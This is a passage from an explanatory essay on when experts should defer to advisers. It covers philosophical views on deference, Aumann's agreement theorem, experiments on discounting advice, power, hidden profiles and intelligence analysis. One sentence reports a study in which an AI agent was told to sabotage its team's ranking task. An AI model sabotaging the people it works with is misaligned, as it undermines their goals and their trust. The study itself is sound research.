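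Raz explicitly assumes that the person has no other relevant information, which is rarely true of an expert. Suppose that in 50 of the 440 disagreements she knows an important fact that the adviser has missed, and that she is right in 45 of them. If she overrules him only in those 50, she raises her total to 840, from the 800 she would get by always following him. So Raz's argument gives her good reason not to second-guess a better adviser when they have the same evidence, but it doesn't show that she should ignore evidence he never had.

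Lackey raises two further objections. First, people raised in a closed community, such as white supremacists, may sincerely judge that they will do best by believing what its leaders teach, and the theory would then count their beliefs as rational. Second, someone who has accepted an authority cannot reject its outrageous claims. If a churchgoer treats her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, then under the theory she can't use any of her evidence to the contrary. Lackey prefers to think of experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh.

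Weighing an adviser's opinion against one's own can also go wrong. Lackey describes someone who knows that she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is very good at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own impressions, she uses the same faulty judgement to do the weighing. An expert who suspects herself of bias in a particular case, for example because she chose the plan that a subordinate now criticises, is in much the same position. Her reason to doubt her first opinion is also a reason to doubt her assessment of the advice.

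Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to machines that are more accurate than their users. He rejects replacement, partly because a user may wrongly assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken her own reasons into account. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of a diagnosis that comes without reasons also has nothing left with which to check it. Lange would have the user defer by default, but withhold or revisit her deference in four circumstances:

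- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a way of weighing the machine's output among the user's other reasons, but in an ordinary case it has the same result as replacement, because the user defers. The two views give different results in the exceptions, the last of which is the expert's own side information. She has to stay alert enough to notice when an exception applies. Lange counts this as an advantage because it keeps her skills in use, but it also takes up some of the attention that deference was supposed to save.

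The reasons for deferring may also have to satisfy other people. Ward (2016) argues in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* that only a weaker kind of deference than Zagzebski's is appropriate in court, or anywhere else that reliance on experts can be publicly justified.

### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that under certain conditions two rational people cannot knowingly disagree. They must start from the same prior probabilities, meaning the ones they would hold before getting any private information, and update them by Bayes' rule. Their current probabilities for some event must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The two figures must then be equal, even if the two people have different evidence and don't tell each other what it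 is.

An expert and an adviser can come to agree by sharing only their opinions, as in the following example. One of nine valves in a plant is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The plant has to shut down if the fault is in valve 3 or valve 4. The chief engineer has a test that shows whether the fault is in valves 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. A technician has one that shows whether it is in valves 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's test works but not its result. The fault is in valve 1, so the chief knows it is in 1–3 and the technician knows it is in 1–4.

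1. The chief puts the chance of a shutdown at 1/3. This rules out valves 7–9, where she would have said 0, but the technician already knew that.
2. The technician puts it at 1/2. This tells the chief that the fault is in valves 1–4, which she already knew.
3. The chief says 1/3 again. If the fault were in valve 4, she would have started with valves 4–6, and the technician's answer would have narrowed these to valve 4 and made her certain of a shutdown. The technician can now rule out valve 4.
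4. The technician changes his figure to 1/3.

The technician learned something when the chief kept her estimate at 1/3, because he knew that she had taken his figure into account. If she habitually ignored him, he would have learned nothing from her answer.

An expert and an adviser can agree without having used all their information. Suppose a pump fails when exactly one of two switches is on, and each person can see a different switch. If the switches are independent and equally likely to be on or off, each person puts the chance of failure at 50%. They agree immediately, and exchanging opinions won't get them any further. If they told each other what they could see, they would know whether the pump would fail. An expert who asks only whether a subordinate agrees can miss a fact that would have settled the matter.

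People constantly disagree while knowing each other's opinions, and keep disagreeing after discussing them. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson use Aumann's theorem and later work on it to argue that people would seldom do this if they cared only about the truth and held themselves to the standards they apply to others. They infer that most such disagreements are not honest in this demanding sense. In their view, people favour their own opinions because they are their own, and usually deceive themselves about it.

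Critics most often reject the assumption of common priors. If two people can rationally start from different probabilities, they can rationally end up with different ones even after sharing everything they know. Cowen and Hanson reply that a person should ask where her priors came from. If she would have had the other person's priors after a different upbringing, she needs a reason to think her own upbringing was the better guide to the truth. Common knowledge is also hard to achieve at work, where discussions are short and subordinates may soften what they say to a superior.

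Even if Cowen and Hanson are right, the theorem doesn't show that the expert is the one who should change their mind. In the valve example, the technician changed their mind and the chief was right not to. Persistent disagreement is a sign that one of the theorem's assumptions has failed, but an outsider would need more evidence to know whether the expert was stubborn, the subordinate was confused or neither had understood the other.

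### Discounting as reasonable caution

People give too little weight to advice in most experiments that can measure it. The review *Social information use and social information waste* found 45 studies in which people underused information from others and four in which they overused it. Cowen and Hanson would see the underuse as a bias in favour of oneself. Jaquiery, in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, suggests instead that it may be a sensible habit carried over from ordinary life, where advice can be dishonest, careless or badly expressed.

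Jaquiery tested whether such a habit could evolve by simulating populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations. Each agent made 60 decisions, each by combining its own estimate with advice from one of its connections in the population. Agents inherited the weight they gave to their own estimates, occasionally with a slight change. Those whose decisions were more accurate were more likely to reproduce. Agents and advisers were equally skilled on average, so when advice was honest and careful, the best weight on one's own estimate was 50%, and longer runs of the simulation settled at that value.

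In one set of simulations, advisers occasionally gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth, and populations evolved to put more weight on their own estimates. Jaquiery reports that misleading advice at a rate of 0.6 to 0.9% was enough to raise this weight to 70–80%, the range typical of experiments. At those rates, around six or seven agents in ten would never receive a misleading answer, so their caution would look like stubbornness to an observer who saw only their own decisions.

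The direction of this effect makes sense, but such rare deception doesn't seem to justify so much discounting. By the formula in the previous section, if both agents are equally skilled, misleading answers as rare and extreme as those described should lower the best weight for advice only from 50% to about 47%. Jaquiery also notes that the outcome depends on how the agents reproduce. If the single best agent produced the whole next generation, that agent would probably be a fully trusting one that had been lucky.

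In a second set of simulations, advisers were honest but took less care over their advice than over their own estimates, so the advice had larger errors. This also produced discounting. When the advice was about 30% noisier, weights of 70 to 80% on one's own estimate appeared, while the formula gives a best weight of about 63%. This part of the defence is easy to accept, because a decision maker bears the consequences and may well think harder than her adviser.

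The agents in the third set were equally competent and tried to help, but half of them inflated their confidence by a factor of up to 1.9, while the other half stated it plainly. Each agent assumed that its adviser expressed confidence the same way it did. A plain speaker could therefore take an exaggerator to be almost twice as confident as it was, and an exaggerator could take a plain speaker to be only about half as confident as it was. Discounting evolved here too, because it protected agents against these misunderstandings.

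These simulations explain why a person might discount advice from a stranger who is as able as she is. They also predict that she will trust an adviser more when she has less reason to suspect him. Jaquiery tested this in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*. Participants estimated dates with help from two equally accurate advisers. The instructions described one as always doing his best and the other as sometimes trying to mislead. Participants rated each piece of advice for honesty before using it. Even when they rated the advice honest, they gave it an average weight of 0.67 if it came from the trusted adviser and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. Only 17 people remained in the analysis, but a second experiment, with 46 people and two groups of advisers, found a smaller difference in the same direction, 0.55 against 0.44.

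People can also have good reason to distrust advisers who have something to gain. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* found that, in a two-player task, a competitive incentive favoured dishonest advice and reduced the influence of what people learned from the other player.

The evidence for misunderstanding is weaker. Jaquiery ran two experiments to see whether people trust an adviser more once they have learned how he expresses confidence. Neither supported the idea, though he suspects the design was at fault. It is also unclear why people would remain wary in an experiment where nobody has a reason to mislead them. Jaquiery suggests that they bring a general expectation about advice that a short experiment can't change, but he describes this as speculation. His own participants showed no sign of discounting everyone, since they gave the trusted adviser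 a weight of more than half.

For some questions, Soll and Mannes secretly swapped the labels on the two estimates, so that a participant saw her own first estimate presented as advice and the adviser's estimate presented as hers. Participants then gave more weight to the adviser's number, believing it was their own. This suggests that they didn't discount advice because they could see the reasons for their own estimates. If they had, they should still have favoured their real estimates after the swap. The result could reflect caution towards other people, a simple preference for whatever one takes to be one's own, or overconfidence.

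Discounting every adviser by the same amount is a crude protection. Someone with several advisers can compare them. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of AI agents ranked equipment for surviving on the Moon, and did almost as well when one member was told to sabotage the team, probably because the majority outweighed it. Someone with a single adviser can check his past advice against what happened. Jaquiery's agents could do neither, since they got no feedback and couldn't tell one adviser from another. An expert who has worked with the same subordinate for years knows how careful he is and what he means by "fairly sure", so she has much less reason than they had to treat his advice like a stranger's.

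## Doubt about one's own ability

An expert may misjudge her own accuracy even if she knows how accurate her adviser is. Suppose she is right 70% of the time but feels 90% sure, and her adviser is right 80% of the time. She correctly applies the rule that she should defer only to someone more likely to be right than she is, but because she overestimates her own accuracy, she refuses his advice. Over 1,000 cases she is right in 700, but she would have been right in 800 if she had always followed him.

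Overconfidence of this kind does harm only when the adviser's accuracy lies between the expert's accuracy and her confidence. She would be right to reject an adviser who is right 60% of the time, and she would follow one who is right 95% of the time despite her inflated confidence. Underconfidence can also do harm. An expert who is right 85% of the time but feels only 70% sure will follow the adviser who is right 80% of the time, and lose five percentage points of accuracy. The expert therefore needs good calibration, meaning confidence that matches her accuracy, and more doubt will help her only if she is overconfident.

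Working with the adviser won't necessarily correct the expert's overconfidence. If she is right 70% of the time, he is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 380 cases out of 1,000. Suppose she seldom finds out who was right and has no other record of his accuracy. If she still believes that she is right 90% of the time, she will have to conclude from the disagreements that he is right only 65% of the time. If she had known his true accuracy from the start, she would have expected only 260 disagreements, and the other 120 would have been a sign that she was less accurate than she thought.

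### Doubt about a case and doubt about skill

An expert can know how accurate she is on average and still not know when to take advice. As an earlier example showed, taking advice only when in doubt can make her more accurate, but only if she doubts herself in the cases where her adviser is more likely to be right than she is. Suppose she is right 90% of the time in the easy half of her cases and 50% in the difficult half, and her adviser is right 80% of the time in both. If she knows only that she averages 70%, she will always follow him and be right 80% of the time, though she could reach 85% by following him only in the difficult cases. If she feels sure in the difficult cases and doubtful in the easy ones, and follows him only when in doubt, she will be right 65% of the time, less than the 70% she would reach without him.

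Official ratings, which are based on results, give competitive chess players good information about their general skill but don't help them know whether they have misjudged a particular position. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) report an experiment with 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. For each of 20 positions from past games, players chose one of four evaluations: a slight or a large advantage for White or for Black. The correct answers came from chess software. Players had eight minutes to evaluate ten positions, then saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to revise their own. The researchers picked one answer at random for each player and paid $10 if it was correct.

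For one set of ten positions, the adviser was an International Master with a rating of 2,335, higher than any player's in the experiment. He had got 75% of the positions right. For the other set, the adviser was a casual player with no rating, who had got only 15% right, fewer than he would have got by guessing. About half of the players knew which adviser they were hearing from. The rest knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be either man.

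The master's advice raised the accuracy of the lower-rated half of the players from 32.9% to 42.5%, and that of the higher-rated half from 41.2% to 50.8%, a gain of 9.6 points for each group. Bouacida and colleagues calculated that both groups would have reached about 73% if each player had followed advice whenever the adviser was more likely than the player to be right. The weaker players therefore lost about 30 points by ignoring good advice, and the stronger ones about 22. The researchers had not planned this calculation, because they had not expected players to use the advice so little.

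The weaker players lost most, but this doesn't mean they were more stubborn. The eight-point difference between the two groups' losses equals the difference in their accuracy before the advice. Among players who knew the advice came from the master and disagreed with him, the weaker ones kept their own answer 47% of the time and the stronger ones 53%. *Why don't we listen to experts?*, Lancaster University's public summary, quotes Foucart as saying that the ablest players were also the most likely to follow expert suggestions when it benefited them, and that listening may be what made them better. The detailed results give this little support. The stronger players adopted the known master's exact answer slightly more often (42.5% of the time against 39.2%), but the weaker ones more often moved part of the way towards it. When players didn't know who the adviser was, the weaker ones adopted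 his answer much more often than the stronger ones.

Keeping an answer against the master was usually a mistake. If the errors were independent, then when he and a player disagreed and one of them was right, it was the master about six times out of seven against a weaker player and about four times out of five against a stronger one. Players who knew his rating had good reason to think him the better judge, yet they kept their own answer about half the time when he disagreed. Either they doubted too few of their particular answers, despite knowing that they were less able in general, or they doubted them and kept them anyway.

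The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because players did not rate their confidence in each answer. Bouacida and colleagues found no significant link between a position's difficulty and whether players followed the advice. One would expect a link if players had doubted themselves most on the hardest positions and acted on that doubt. The researchers suggest that players may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or become attached to answers they had spent time on. Players' scores on a questionnaire about how much they liked to be in control did not predict who kept their answers.

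### Who goes looking for advice

The chess players saw advice whether they wanted it or not. When people have to ask for advice, an overconfident person may never find out what the adviser thinks. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, analysed a randomised trial with older Californians choosing among 22 prescription drug plans under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Some could use an online tool that showed how each plan would suit them, and others could use a version that also showed an algorithm's score for each plan. Both versions changed people's choices, and the one with the scores changed them more.

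The researchers had administrative data on everyone they invited, including those who never signed up, so they could use a statistical model to predict how much each person would have responded to the tool. The people with the largest predicted responses were the least likely to sign up. About 80% of those who did sign up used the tool, and even without it, these users would have been 17 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who signed up but never opened it. The tool therefore mostly reached people who were already shopping around.

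This may have had little to do with confidence. People with less income, less education and less affinity for information technology were also less likely to take part, and they may have found the tool off-putting or never considered changing plans. A large response to advice also doesn't necessarily mean a large benefit, since the algorithm's scores reflected its designers' view of what makes a plan good. And the participants were consumers, not experts. Still, the trial gives a reason to be careful with any service that experts consult when they feel the need, because the people who use it may not be the people it would help most.

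*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) looked more directly at what people think they know. In the study, 529 people recruited online played a game about three diners who split the bill equally. In each round, each diner ordered a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. Lobster was always the better choice for one diner in a single round, but all three did better if everyone ordered hot dogs than if everyone ordered lobster. The other two diners were computer programs that reacted to the participant's earlier orders, so participants had to work out their habits to choose the best order. Participants could get a recommendation by moving the mouse over a computer adviser called the Dining Guru.

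Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with games of this kind. After some training, they took an eleven-question test on the rules and on which dish to order in various situations. People who claimed more familiarity did worse on the test (a correlation of about −0.3), followed the Dining Guru's advice less often, and played slightly worse. Following the advice more often would have helped them, since participants made the best choice in 59% of rounds on average, while the adviser's recommendations were right 78% of the time in its most accurate version and 60% in its least accurate.

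Oddly, the people who claimed more familiarity said they trusted the Dining Guru more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that they may have been polite, or may have thought the advice good but their own judgement better. If the second explanation is right, an expert can sincerely praise her adviser and still overrule him, because she is comparing him with an inflated view of herself. But some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and they would claim both familiarity and trust without having much of either. Claiming to know an obscure game is also very different from the confidence that a surgeon gains over twenty years. The study does show that self-reported knowledge can be a misleading measure of skill, which is a problem for researchers who sort "experts" from "novices" by asking them.

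### Power and confidence

Experts with the final say usually have some power over their advisers, and power can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports a study in which 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They next spent a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over others, a time when they lacked it, or what they had eaten in the past three days. They then rated their confidence in their estimates, saw another person's estimates and gave their final answers.

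Participants who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident, at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 for the other two groups. They had made their estimates of the coins before they wrote anything, and those estimates were no better than the other groups', so greater accuracy can't explain their higher confidence.

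The advice in this experiment was always correct, so anyone who ignored it was bound to lose accuracy. In a further experiment, people estimated tuition fees at seven American universities, and the advice consisted of real estimates from earlier participants, which varied in accuracy. People who had written about having power again gave advice less weight than those who had written about lacking it (0.19 against 0.25). Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the other group. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086), so the evidence that power made people less accurate is weaker than the evidence that it made them listen less.

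Writing about power for a few minutes is very different from having it at work, but See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a graduate business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. The participants rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how much the participants took colleagues' opinions into account. Those who reported more power were more confident, and their co-workers rated them slightly less open to advice. The survey didn't measure accuracy, so some of the powerful people may have had good reason to rely on their own judgment.

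In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) report that people who felt powerful also discounted advice from experts and novices equally, while other participants gave experts more weight. Tost and colleagues attribute this partly to competitiveness, because a powerful person may see an expert adviser as a rival and become more sure of her own answer. When they led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their adviser, those participants again gave more weight to experts.

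### Fear of losing one's position

Seljeseth (2018), in *The Inevitable Thucydides's Trap?*, ran three experiments with about 500 students and found signs that leaders listen less when their power is at risk, even though they might seem to have less reason to feel sure of themselves.

In the first experiment, students estimated from pictures how many peas were in three glasses. Seljeseth then told some of them that they would lead another person in a later task. Half of these leaders could count on keeping the position. The rest would lose it to their subordinate if the subordinate did better in a second round of estimates. In that round, all of them saw the same pictures together with another person's estimates, which were in fact correct. The threatened leaders had an extra reason to be accurate, and therefore to use the advice.

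In the second experiment, the adviser was described as either an average performer or one of the top 5%. In the third, the students predicted share prices, and the adviser was either a top performer or an equally good computer algorithm. The table gives the average weight of advice in each case.

| Experiment | Adviser | Secure leaders | Threatened leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier participant, ability unknown | 0.34 | 0.24 |
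| 2 | Average performer | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | Top performer | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Top performer | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Equally good algorithm | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Secure leaders gave a top performer's advice much more weight than an average performer's, but threatened leaders gave both about the same. In the third experiment, threatened leaders gave far more weight to the algorithm than to a person of equal ability, while secure leaders gave the two about equal weight. This counts against the idea that threat simply makes people rigid, because a rigid leader would have held on to her estimate whoever disagreed. Seljeseth's explanation is that following a person's advice can look like admitting that the person is more competent, whereas an algorithm isn't competing for the leader's job.

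The third experiment gives the clearest evidence. In the first, the overall difference between secure leaders, threatened leaders and a control group was not statistically significant, but the planned comparison between secure and threatened leaders was. In the second, the evidence that threat changed the effect of the adviser's expertise was also marginal, and threatened leaders listened to an average performer at least as much as secure leaders did. The participants were students who had not led anyone, and they took advice from people they would never meet.

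If Seljeseth is right, threat works quite differently from the doubt that makes advice useful. A leader who doubts her answer thinks that it may be wrong, and this gives her a reason to find out what the adviser thinks. A leader who feels threatened worries about what will happen to her if she is seen to change her mind. The two can be put into one rule. Let p be her confidence in her answer and q the adviser's accuracy, as before, and let k be the loss of standing she expects from following him, measured on the same scale. She will follow him only if:

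q − p > k

Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time. If doubt lowers her confidence from 70% to 60%, the gain she expects from the advice rises from 10 points to 20. But if k is 30 points, she will refuse the advice in both cases. With an equally accurate algorithm, k might be close to zero, and then she would accept the advice. The rule fits the second experiment less well, since a better adviser should still have had more influence on a threatened leader. Deferring to a top performer may feel like a greater concession, so that k rises with q, which would resemble the rivalry that Tost and colleagues describe.

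People often call a leader "insecure" without saying whether she doubts her judgement or fears for her job. An adviser who tries to make her listen by pointing out her past mistakes may increase both the doubt and the fear, and the fear could easily have the stronger effect. In a survey of real leaders and their followers, Seljeseth found that leaders who felt their position was under threat tended to see their followers as less competent. Such leaders would be less inclined to believe that a follower knew something they didn't.

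Leaders may overestimate how much standing they lose by listening. In the survey by See and colleagues, co-workers who considered someone a good leader also tended to say that the person took advice. Part of this link may only reflect how much they liked the person, and we can't infer from it how people judge a leader who gives way to a subordinate during a dispute.

### When confident experts are right to refuse

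Confident people are often confident because they know more, so an expert who refused every piece of advice might still be doing the right thing. See and colleagues acknowledge that confidence and accuracy usually go together, although the correlation is often weak. In the chess experiment, players had good reason to refuse the casual player's advice. Those who knew it came from him and disagreed with it kept their own answer about 80% of the time. Assuming independent errors, as before, when only one of the two was right, it was the player at least twice as often as the adviser, and about four times as often for the stronger players. Some players followed him anyway, and average accuracy was three or four points lower after his advice than before, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

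How often an expert refuses advice is therefore a poor guide to whether she is overconfident. The same chess players were mostly right to ignore the casual player and mostly wrong to ignore the master. Urging them to be more open to advice in general would have helped them when the advice came from the master but hurt them when it came from the casual player.

An overconfident expert can also use her confidence to decide when to take advice, provided it is higher when she is more likely to be right. Suppose her past cases show that she was right 85% of the time when she felt 95% sure, and 65% of the time when she felt 85% sure. Her adviser is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case. If she takes her confidence at face value, she will reject his advice in both. If she checks her record, she will learn to reject it only when she feels 95% sure, which she could not have known otherwise.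 With equal numbers of each kind of case, this raises her accuracy from 75% to 82.5%.

To keep such a record, she needs to find out whether she was right, and in some jobs she often can't. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court if released. The judge's record covers only released defendants, so a judge who is too strict can stay confident for years without seeing any evidence of the mistake.

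## The belief that the adviser has information the expert lacks

An expert who is sure of her judgement may still have good reason to listen to an adviser, because skill at reading evidence doesn't help with evidence she hasn't seen. But she usually doesn't know what he knows, and often her only clue is that he recommends something she didn't expect.

### What a surprising recommendation reveals

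Suppose a bank's head of lending is reviewing loan applications that look safe on paper, and an analyst who has visited the firms recommends approving or refusing each one. In 50 of every 1,000 applications, he has learned something damaging that isn't in the file, and he recommends refusing 45 of them. He has nothing to add on the other 950, but he recommends refusing 19 of them through error or excessive caution. He therefore recommends refusal 64 times, and in 45 of these, or about 70%, he knows something she doesn't. She should take his objections seriously, even though he has damaging information on only 5% of applications.

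If the analyst were careless and wrongly recommended refusal in 190 of the 950, only 45 of his 235 objections, or 19%, would rest on something new. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds that he knows something new, given his recommendation = odds beforehand × (how often he would recommend this if he did) / (how often he would recommend this if he didn't)

To judge whether a surprising recommendation reflects information she lacks, the expert needs to know how often the adviser makes such recommendations for no good reason, and how likely he was beforehand to have learned anything new. If he has read only the file she has read, that likelihood is close to zero, and a strange recommendation probably means one of them has misread it.

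He may also reason well but lack a fact that she has. Suppose he objects to a loan because the firm has lost its largest customer, but she knows that the customer signed a new contract yesterday. His advice was sensible given what he knew, and she is right to override it. She can find out that he didn't know about the contract by asking for his reason. If she assumes he has misjudged the firm, she may wrongly trust him less next time.

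An adviser can also have side information when he makes the recommendation the expert expected. In five of the 50 cases above, the analyst knows something damaging but recommends approval, perhaps because he thinks it unimportant. An expert who asks for reasons only when she is surprised will not learn what he knows in these five cases.

Learning from each other's decisions alone can take a long time. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) describes a machine and a person with the same goal but different information. The machine makes a recommendation, the person chooses an action, and both see the result. Neither observes what the other would have done in different circumstances. In the worst case, the machine has to test its possible rules for giving advice more or less one at a time, so with 1,000 possible rules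 instead of 10, it needs about 100 times as many cases to find the best one. If the two shared their information and rules, it would need only about three times as many. The hundredfold increase holds even if the machine can add an explanation to its recommendation, such as a highlighted image. But the person in the model never explains her decisions to the machine, which sees only her action and its result. An expert who tells her adviser why she overruled him gives him more to learn from.

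### Reasons the expert cannot see

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, describe a common explanation for egocentric discounting. People know the reasons for their own opinion but usually see only the adviser's conclusion. If they weigh each opinion by the evidence they can see for it, their own will seem better supported. An expert may be especially prone to this, since she can think of many reasons for her view. She would be wrong to assume the adviser had no reasons just because she can't see them, since the recommendation itself is evidence that the adviser had some.

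Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel wanted to find out what happens when people have no reasons of their own, so they asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. About half saw the name of each food, gave an estimate, and then saw five other people's estimates before giving a final answer. The rest saw a letter in place of the food's name and six estimates by people who had known what the food was.

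The students who didn't know the food gave more accurate answers, off by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for those who did know. The students who knew the food kept their first estimate in 52.5% of cases. They had six estimates, including their own, but were only about as accurate as the average of two estimates picked at random. They were still more confident, giving themselves a 56% chance of being close to the truth, compared with 47% for the others.

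In a second study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel didn't ask anyone for a first estimate, and the errors were almost the same, at 66 and 76 calories. So committing to a number doesn't seem to have caused the problem. Knowing the name of the food was enough, probably because the students then formed their own opinion and favoured estimates close to it.

These results fit the explanation, but they may also reflect people's attachment to their own opinions, since people who have no reasons of their own also have no opinion to be attached to. The label-swapping experiment by Soll and Mannes described earlier suggests that attachment plays a part.

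Experts would also lose more accuracy than these students by setting aside what they know, because the students' own guesses were no better than anyone else's. Suppose each of five advisers has nine times the expert's error variance, and all six people make independent errors. The best weight on the expert's own estimate is then 9/14, or 64%. If she averaged all six estimates equally, her error variance would be 28% higher than if she had ignored the advisers.

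### Facts that only one person holds

An adviser's information can't help an expert who lacks it unless the adviser mentions it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while the others each had four good and four bad. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate.

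In another version, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his good ones. They also read all four of a rival's good points but only one of his bad ones. The four members together still had all the information, so they could have worked out who was best by sharing it. But only 24% of groups chose the best candidate, about the same as the share of individuals who had favoured him before the discussion. Psychologists call this way of distributing information a hidden profile.

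Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. The chance that somebody mentions a fact all four know is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30% for a fact only one member knows. Discussions therefore tend to favour shared facts even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

People's preferences make this worse. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), which uses a task of this kind, cites evidence that members are more likely to share facts that support the option they already favour. In *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm* (2003), Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found that many people kept their first choice even after receiving all the facts, because they judged the facts supporting it to be more important. Getting an adviser to speak may therefore not be enough if the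 expert has already made up her mind.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. They were about eight times less likely to find the best option when the information was split among members than when every member had all of it. Groups that mentioned a larger proportion of their unshared facts tended to decide better.

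Paying people for good decisions doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each characteristic of the candidates a numerical rating and paid participants for choosing the best candidate. Groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Forgetting may be part of the cause, since people can share only the facts they remember.

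In most of these experiments, students of equal standing had to agree on a decision. *Diagnosing Groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1996) came closer to the situation of an expert with subordinates. It studied 24 medical teams, each made up of a resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training), a more junior doctor and a medical student. The members watched different versions of an interview with a patient before discussing the diagnosis. They were more likely to mention facts that everyone had seen, and mentioned them earlier. But as the discussion went on, the team leaders repeated unshared facts more and more often. An experienced leader may therefore correct some of the imbalance, if someone mentions the unshared facts in the first place.

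In a discussion, an expert may hear her staff repeat what she already knows and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that they have nothing to add. Knowing who has been told what can help. Stewart and Stasser (1995), in *Expert Role Assignment and Information Sampling during Collective Recall and Decision Making*, found that groups mentioned more unshared facts when members knew which candidate each person had extra information about.

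In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), one form of facilitation by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also cut the repetition of shared facts roughly in half. This leaves more time for unshared facts, but members still have to mention them.

### Intelligence advice to political leaders

A political leader may know a great deal about foreign affairs, meet other leaders in person and have many sources besides the intelligence services. Richard Betts and Stephen Marrin, who study intelligence, argue that such leaders often act as their own analysts. On this view, they value the services mainly for secret facts, and less for their judgement of what those facts mean. Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) argues that in the best-known intelligence failures, the crucial mistakes were most often made by decision makers, and seldom by those who collected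 the information. Marrin's *Why Strategic Intelligence Analysis Has Limited Influence on American Foreign Policy* (2017) argues that analysis often has little effect because policymakers do their own.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 seems to support them. In August, John McCone, the director of the CIA, told President Kennedy he suspected that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He inferred this from the air-defence sites the Soviets were building there, which other officials also knew about. A formal intelligence estimate in September concluded that the Soviets probably wouldn't do it. On 14 October, a spy plane photographed the missile sites. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later and began planning his response at once.

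McCone was right, but that doesn't mean Kennedy was wrong to wait. McCone had drawn a different conclusion from evidence that other analysts had also seen, and most of them disagreed with him. The photographs gave everybody a new fact, which would have persuaded almost any leader, including one who took analysis very seriously.

A CIA memorandum of June 1964 is a better test because it consisted mostly of judgement. President Johnson had asked whether the rest of South-East Asia would fall to communism if Laos and South Vietnam did. The CIA's Board of National Estimates answered that probably no other country would fall quickly, with the possible exception of Cambodia. Officials kept using the domino argument, and the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam the next year. But the Board also warned that losing Laos and South Vietnam would badly damage America's position in the region,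 so Johnson could have accepted the whole analysis and still gone to war.

A few famous cases can't show how often leaders ignore analysis, because historians tend to study decisions that went badly, and a leader may absorb an analyst's view without recording where it came from. It is also hard to say whether leaders lose much by relying on themselves. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, examined about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them generally accurate and, if anything, underconfident. The analysts' judgement may therefore be worth having even when they have no secret information. But Mandel and Barnes didn't compare it with that of the officials who read the reports.

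A leader who already knows most of what is in the analysis can reasonably prefer secret information, since it is more likely to be new to her. But it may also be false. In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Travers, Van Boven and Judd found that people gave information more weight in foreign policy decisions when they believed it was secret. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories from an informant known as Curveball, who later admitted making them up. Secrecy made his claims seem valuable and limited how many people could check them.

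### Overlap and double counting

Even when an adviser knows something new, much of his advice may rest on facts the expert already has. If she treats his opinion as entirely separate evidence, she counts those facts twice, an error called correlation neglect.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people account for information that reports have in common. Participants estimated an unknown number from signals produced by four computers. In one condition, they saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with one of the other three. Suppose the first computer gives 40 and the others each give 20. The participant sees 40, 30, 30 and 30. Averaging these gives 32.5, but the average of the four original signals is 25. Participants knew how the reports were made, so they could have worked out the original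 signals. Many did, but many others treated the reports as independent.

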